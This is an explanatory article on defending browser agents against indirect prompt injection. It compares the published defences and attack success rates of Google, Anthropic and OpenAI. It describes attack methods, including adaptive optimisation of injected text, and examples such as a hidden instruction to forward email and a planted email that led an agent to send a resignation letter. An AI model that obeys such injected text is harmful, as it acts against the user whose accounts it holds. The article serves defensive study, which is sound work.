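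Thousands of people may use an application built on OpenAI's models through a single business's account. OpenAI lets the business attach a safety identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can restrict one person who asks about pathogens without cutting off everyone else. The identifier is optional. A business that omits it shares less about its users but risks all of them losing access because of one person's requests.

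## Hidden instructions in web pages: defending browser agents

Account monitoring links harmful requests to the person who sent them. It does little against indirect prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim rather than to whoever hid the instructions, and closing it would punish only the victim.

The danger is greatest with browser agents, which read pages, click and type in a user's browser, often while logged in to the user's accounts. Anthropic sells one as an extension called Claude in Chrome, and OpenAI built one into its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Google's Gemini models can also read a user's email and calendar and act on what they find.

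### Why a content filter can miss the attack

In a jailbreak, the user wants forbidden content, and a filter can look for that content in the answer. But an injected instruction may contain nothing forbidden. "Forward my latest email to Sam" is an ordinary request when the user types it, and becomes harmful only when a stranger has hidden it in a web page. The harm also lies in the agent's actions, which may not show in its answer, since the agent may send the email in the background while giving the user a good summary of the page.

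Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions, because they look legitimate. Refusal training and tests based on harmful questions therefore reveal little about an agent's resistance to injection.

Injecting instructions is harder in one respect than eliciting offensive text, because an injection usually has to produce one exact action, with the right recipient and contents, while many different answers would count as offensive. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the agent often sent the attacker an email containing the word "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the private data.

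### One web page and four defences

Suppose an agent can read web pages, read email and send email. A user asks it to summarise a bakery's page about bread-making classes, but the page contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's latest email to an unfamiliar address.

After the agent fetches a page, an input filter can scan the text before the model acts on it. The filter must look for attempts to direct the agent, whatever their subject, which is difficult because web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as "preheat the oven" or "email us to book". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes probes for this purpose. When a probe detects a likely attack, the system keeps the page but warns the model to treat the text with suspicion and to check with the user if necessary. A false alarm does little harm because the user still gets the summary.

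If the filter misses the hidden text, the model's training is the next defence. A well-trained model summarises the classes, leaves the email alone and perhaps mentions that the page contained a suspicious instruction.

If training fails too and the model tries to forward an email, a separate classifier can check the action before it runs. The user asked for a summary of a page about bread, and forwarding an email has nothing to do with that, so the classifier blocks it. Shi and colleagues tested a version that receives only the user's request and the model's response. Withholding the page prevents the attacker's text from influencing the classifier, but it makes some legitimate actions hard to judge. If the user had said "do whatever the page says to book a place", the classifier couldn't tell whether sending an email was part of the booking.

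The last defence is to limit what the agent can do. An agent without access to the user's email can't forward any of it, even if the hidden text has completely misled the agent.

Checks on incoming text and on outgoing actions should complement each other, because they examine different things. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both independently. Both checks could still fail together if the injected instruction resembles the user's own task. For example, if a user asks an agent to "sort out my inbox", an injected instruction to forward almost any email could plausibly pass as part of that task.

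Academic researchers have paid little attention to the action stage. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Only 4.7 per cent dealt with weaknesses at that stage, such as misuse of tools, and papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1. Much of the evidence on checking actions therefore comes from the companies that sell the agents.

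### Training a model to rank instructions by source

A model receives all its text as one stream, so one remedy is to train it to give instructions different authority depending on their source. Shi and colleagues credit this idea, called the instruction hierarchy, to Wallace and colleagues, whose 2024 work improved robustness with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

In a typical ranking, the developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's request, then anything a tool returns, such as the text of a page. Training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the correct response follows the higher one. In the bakery example, the user's request for a summary outranks the hidden instruction to forward an email. The model should still use the page as information, so it can report that the bakery wants bookings by email without sending an email itself.

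Like refusal, this ranking is only a learned tendency. A developer can also try to create this ranking through the prompt alone. In spotlighting, for example, the developer inserts special markers throughout the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions between them. Shi and colleagues found spotlighting only marginally successful in their tests.

### Google: training on attacks that adapt

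Shi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make Gemini send out private data, such as a passport number that the user had mentioned earlier in a conversation. The attacker can't read that conversation, so the same injected text has to work on many users. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker wants

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[A\big(M(x_{\text{user}},\, d_{\text{priv}},\, x_{\text{adv}}),\; d_{\text{priv}}\big)\Big]$$

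Here $x_{\text{user}}$ is the user's request, $d_{\text{priv}}$ the private data, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the injected text and $M$ the model. The function $A$ is 1 if the model's output contains a working command that sends the private data to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The best injected text is the one that succeeds most often across requests and private data the attacker has never seen.

The researchers approximated this with 2,000 invented conversations for each scenario. They used three automated methods to refine the injected text on some of these conversations, then measured how often the best result worked on others. In every scenario, at least one method succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 without defences. A highly successful text could cost less than $10 to produce.

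They then added eight defences, one at a time, in a scenario where the attack arrived in a calendar invitation. Against a perplexity filter strict enough to wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless text, the best attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, since two of the three attack methods produce fluent prose. The most effective defence was a simple warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal the user's private information. A similar explanation placed before the retrieved text helped much less.

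All three attack methods were tested against each of the eight defences, first with text prepared against the undefended model and then with text adapted to the defence. The adapted text did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations. The unadapted text did better in the other eight combinations, possibly because a defended model gives an automated attacker less useful feedback. Developers therefore have to test defences with both kinds of text.

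For Gemini 2.5, Google built part of the defence into the model through training. The researchers generated thousands of successful attacks and paired each with a response that ignored the injected instruction and completed the user's task. They produced these responses by running the older model with the warning, then used the check against the user's request to discard any that still obeyed the attacker. They fine-tuned the new model on the pairs and also used reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how well the defence works on unfamiliar tools.

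| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in many branches | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Rewriting with a critic's advice | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adding random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89 to 42 per cent, a drop of slightly more than half. (The paper's "47 per cent reduction" is in percentage points.) Training nearly eliminated attacks that relied on random tokens, but did much less against fluent text. The branching method's success rate hardly fell with the unfamiliar calendar tool. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability may have limited the improvement, because models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

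The researchers ran 1,799 prompts with attacks prepared for Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92 per cent of the time on that model and 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the worst calendar result from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. The warning alone had brought Gemini 2.0 down to 10.8 per cent, so most of the protection in this scenario came from one paragraph in the prompt. The warning would hinder a user who wanted the agent to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it works well in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra action, but might do worse against an attack that takes several steps.

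### Anthropic: rewards for ignoring injected text

Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension with a limited group of users in August 2025. At that stage, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6 to 11.2 per cent when the agent acted without asking for approval, according to figures quoted by Willison (2025).

In November 2025, Anthropic described two main improvements. The first was reinforcement learning against simulated injections. The developer builds an imitation website or inbox, hides an instruction in it, such as one to send an email, and gives the model an ordinary task. The model earns a reward when it identifies the injected instruction and refuses to follow it. Unlike RLHF, this doesn't need a person to compare two answers, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email. The simulated tasks also need to include plenty of harmless pages, or the model could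 earn rewards by treating everything it reads as an injection.

Second, Anthropic improved its classifiers, which scan all untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. It also changed how the system steers the model after a classifier flags something.

Anthropic tested these safeguards with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. The older safeguards cut this only to 7.6 per cent, while the improved ones cut it to 1.4 per cent. For three other models, the success rate fell from between 12.0 and 13.8 per cent without safeguards to between 1.9 and 2.4 per cent with the improved ones.

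These are success rates for individual attacks. If each attempt has a 1.4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 76 per cent. The real figure is probably lower because successes tend to cluster in the environments where the agent is weakest. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1 per cent still represented meaningful risk.

### OpenAI: an attacker that rehearses

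OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a different use of reinforcement learning, which is to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker writes an injection and submits it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and resubmit the injection several times before committing to a final version. Outsiders can't read the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

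In one example, the attacker planted an email with instructions to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email while working through the inbox and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, a much more demanding test than Google's single extra action.

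OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that currently succeed, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. It can also add techniques seen in real attacks, a process similar to Peng and colleagues' rapid response for jailbreaks. OpenAI released a newly trained version of the agent to all Atlas users in December 2025. The announcement contains no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

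| Developer | Training | Added defences | Attack success before and after | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on generated attacks | Warning after retrieved text | Calendar: 100% before training, 94.6% after, 6.2% with warning | Thousands of queries to prepare one text |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Reinforcement learning on simulated injections | Classifiers on untrusted content | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with them | 100 in each environment |
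| OpenAI, Atlas | Training against an attacker that learns by reinforcement | Monitoring, safety instructions, confirmations | Not published | Repeated rehearsals in a simulator |

The table's figures for Claude and Gemini measure different things, so they don't show that Claude was far safer. Google reports the success rate of the single best text that its attackers found, while Anthropic reports the average over all the attacks its models encountered. An attacker who has found a text that works has no reason to keep using the others.

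### Stronger attacks and newer models

By 2026, Anthropic's newer models had outgrown its original browser test. Not one attack in it succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without probes or classifiers. Anthropic therefore replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers:

| Model | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (probes available in November 2025) |
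| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (newer probes and a check on actions) |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a 1.4 per cent attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The new attacks succeeded about 12 times as often against the model with the strongest safeguards of that time. Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and its grading method, but the new attacks are the most likely reason for such a large gap. An attack success rate near zero may therefore mean only that the test has become too easy.

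Opus 5 did much better on the same attacks. Training accounts for the fall from 17.6 to 3.8 per cent, and the newer safeguards stopped the remaining attacks. The figures don't show how much the probes and the check on actions each contributed. With both in place, attacks also failed every time against Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, and succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against Fable 5, only in scenarios that Anthropic considered low in severity. The announcement doesn't say how often the check blocked actions that the user wanted.

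The Opus 5 system card also reports a browser test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal. It is a good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent might face, an agent with a true failure rate of 2.3 per cent would still pass all 129 about one time in 20. Attackers will also look for scenarios that the test left out.

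Results for one kind of agent may not apply to another. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that 200 injection attempts all failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

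### How success rises with repeated attempts

Few companies publish figures like these. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate rose with more attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. Anthropic's products may look worse in news reports simply because the company publishes more of its failures.

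Tests from the security firm Gray Swan allow a better comparison between companies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier benchmark, on which attacks against rival models succeeded up to 92 per cent of the time. Gray Swan built the newer benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. It covers 28 scenarios, such as stealing data, deleting files and making payments, and contains 1,130 attacks by human competitors, chosen because they worked on several models.

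The last column below shows what the success rate would be if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success as the first.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
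| Claude Opus 5 | Newer | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

An attacker's chance of success rises steeply with more attempts, but more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. This is probably because a model resists nearly every attack in some scenarios and is easily compromised in others. Repeated attempts help little in a well-defended scenario, but an attacker who can choose the scenario may need only a few.

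On the newer benchmark, the best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5 per cent after 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, reached 43.9 per cent. Anthropic published these results itself, although the attacks came from outside. It tested its own models without safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Claude in that respect. But the attacks are a fixed collection that nobody adapted to Opus 5. Adapting attacks can make a large difference, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they defeated most of the 12 defences they attacked.

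### Whether a small success rate is small enough

Willison called the August 2025 figure of 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that releasing browser agents without completely reliable protection could be a good idea. An agent logged in to someone's email and bank can do lasting damage in a single action, and an attacker can reach thousands of agents by putting text on one page that they all read.

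A hypothetical example shows how much the newer figures change this. Suppose a million people use a browser agent, each agent reads 20 pages a day, and one page in a million contains an injection aimed at it. The agents would encounter 20 injections a day, and attackers would take over about two agents a day at a success rate of 11.2 per cent, but only about one every 17 days at 0.3 per cent. The lower rate may be an acceptable risk for most users.

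The risk is greater for someone an attacker has singled out. An attacker can easily send a company director 15 emails, and on the newer Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts had a 2 per cent chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20 per cent chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker can also wait until the company connects the agent to something more valuable.

Few people expect the rate of successful injections to reach zero and stay there. OpenAI compares injection with scams aimed at people and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reports that experts call the risk "a feature not a bug". An agent is useful because it can read text and act on it, and injections exploit the same ability.

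The main reply to Willison's objection is to limit what a successful attack can achieve. Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's accounts. OpenAI recommends this mode whenever a task doesn't require logging in, and otherwise suggests giving the agent access only to the sites it needs. The company also advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for an injected instruction to pass as part of the task. Claude in Chrome lets users grant or withdraw access to individual websites.

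Unlike filters and training, these limits work even if nothing detects the attack. In the bakery example, a logged-out agent could follow the hidden instruction and still have no email to forward. The protection is strongest when the agent can't both read private data and send anything out, but this restriction also rules out many tasks people want an agent for, such as answering their email.

For those tasks, the agent can ask the user to confirm before it acts. Atlas does this for consequential actions such as purchases and sending email, and Fortune (2025) describes a Watch Mode that keeps users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. The user in OpenAI's example would probably have noticed a request to approve a letter of resignation. A changed account number in a payment is easier to miss, and someone who has approved 50 sensible requests may not read the next one carefully.

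A developer can also build strict rules into the software around the model. Shi and colleagues recommend combining their training with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component. The rules must hold whatever the model has read, so the system's safety doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

Anthropic has moved towards interrupting users less. In August 2025, it advised against letting its extension act without approval, and by default the agent asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. A year later, the action classifier approves steps that it classifies as safe, and according to Anthropic's user guidance, automatic approval is the default in one version of the extension. This is much more convenient, but it replaces a person's review with another model's. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves, and businesses can restrict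 the extension to approved sites.
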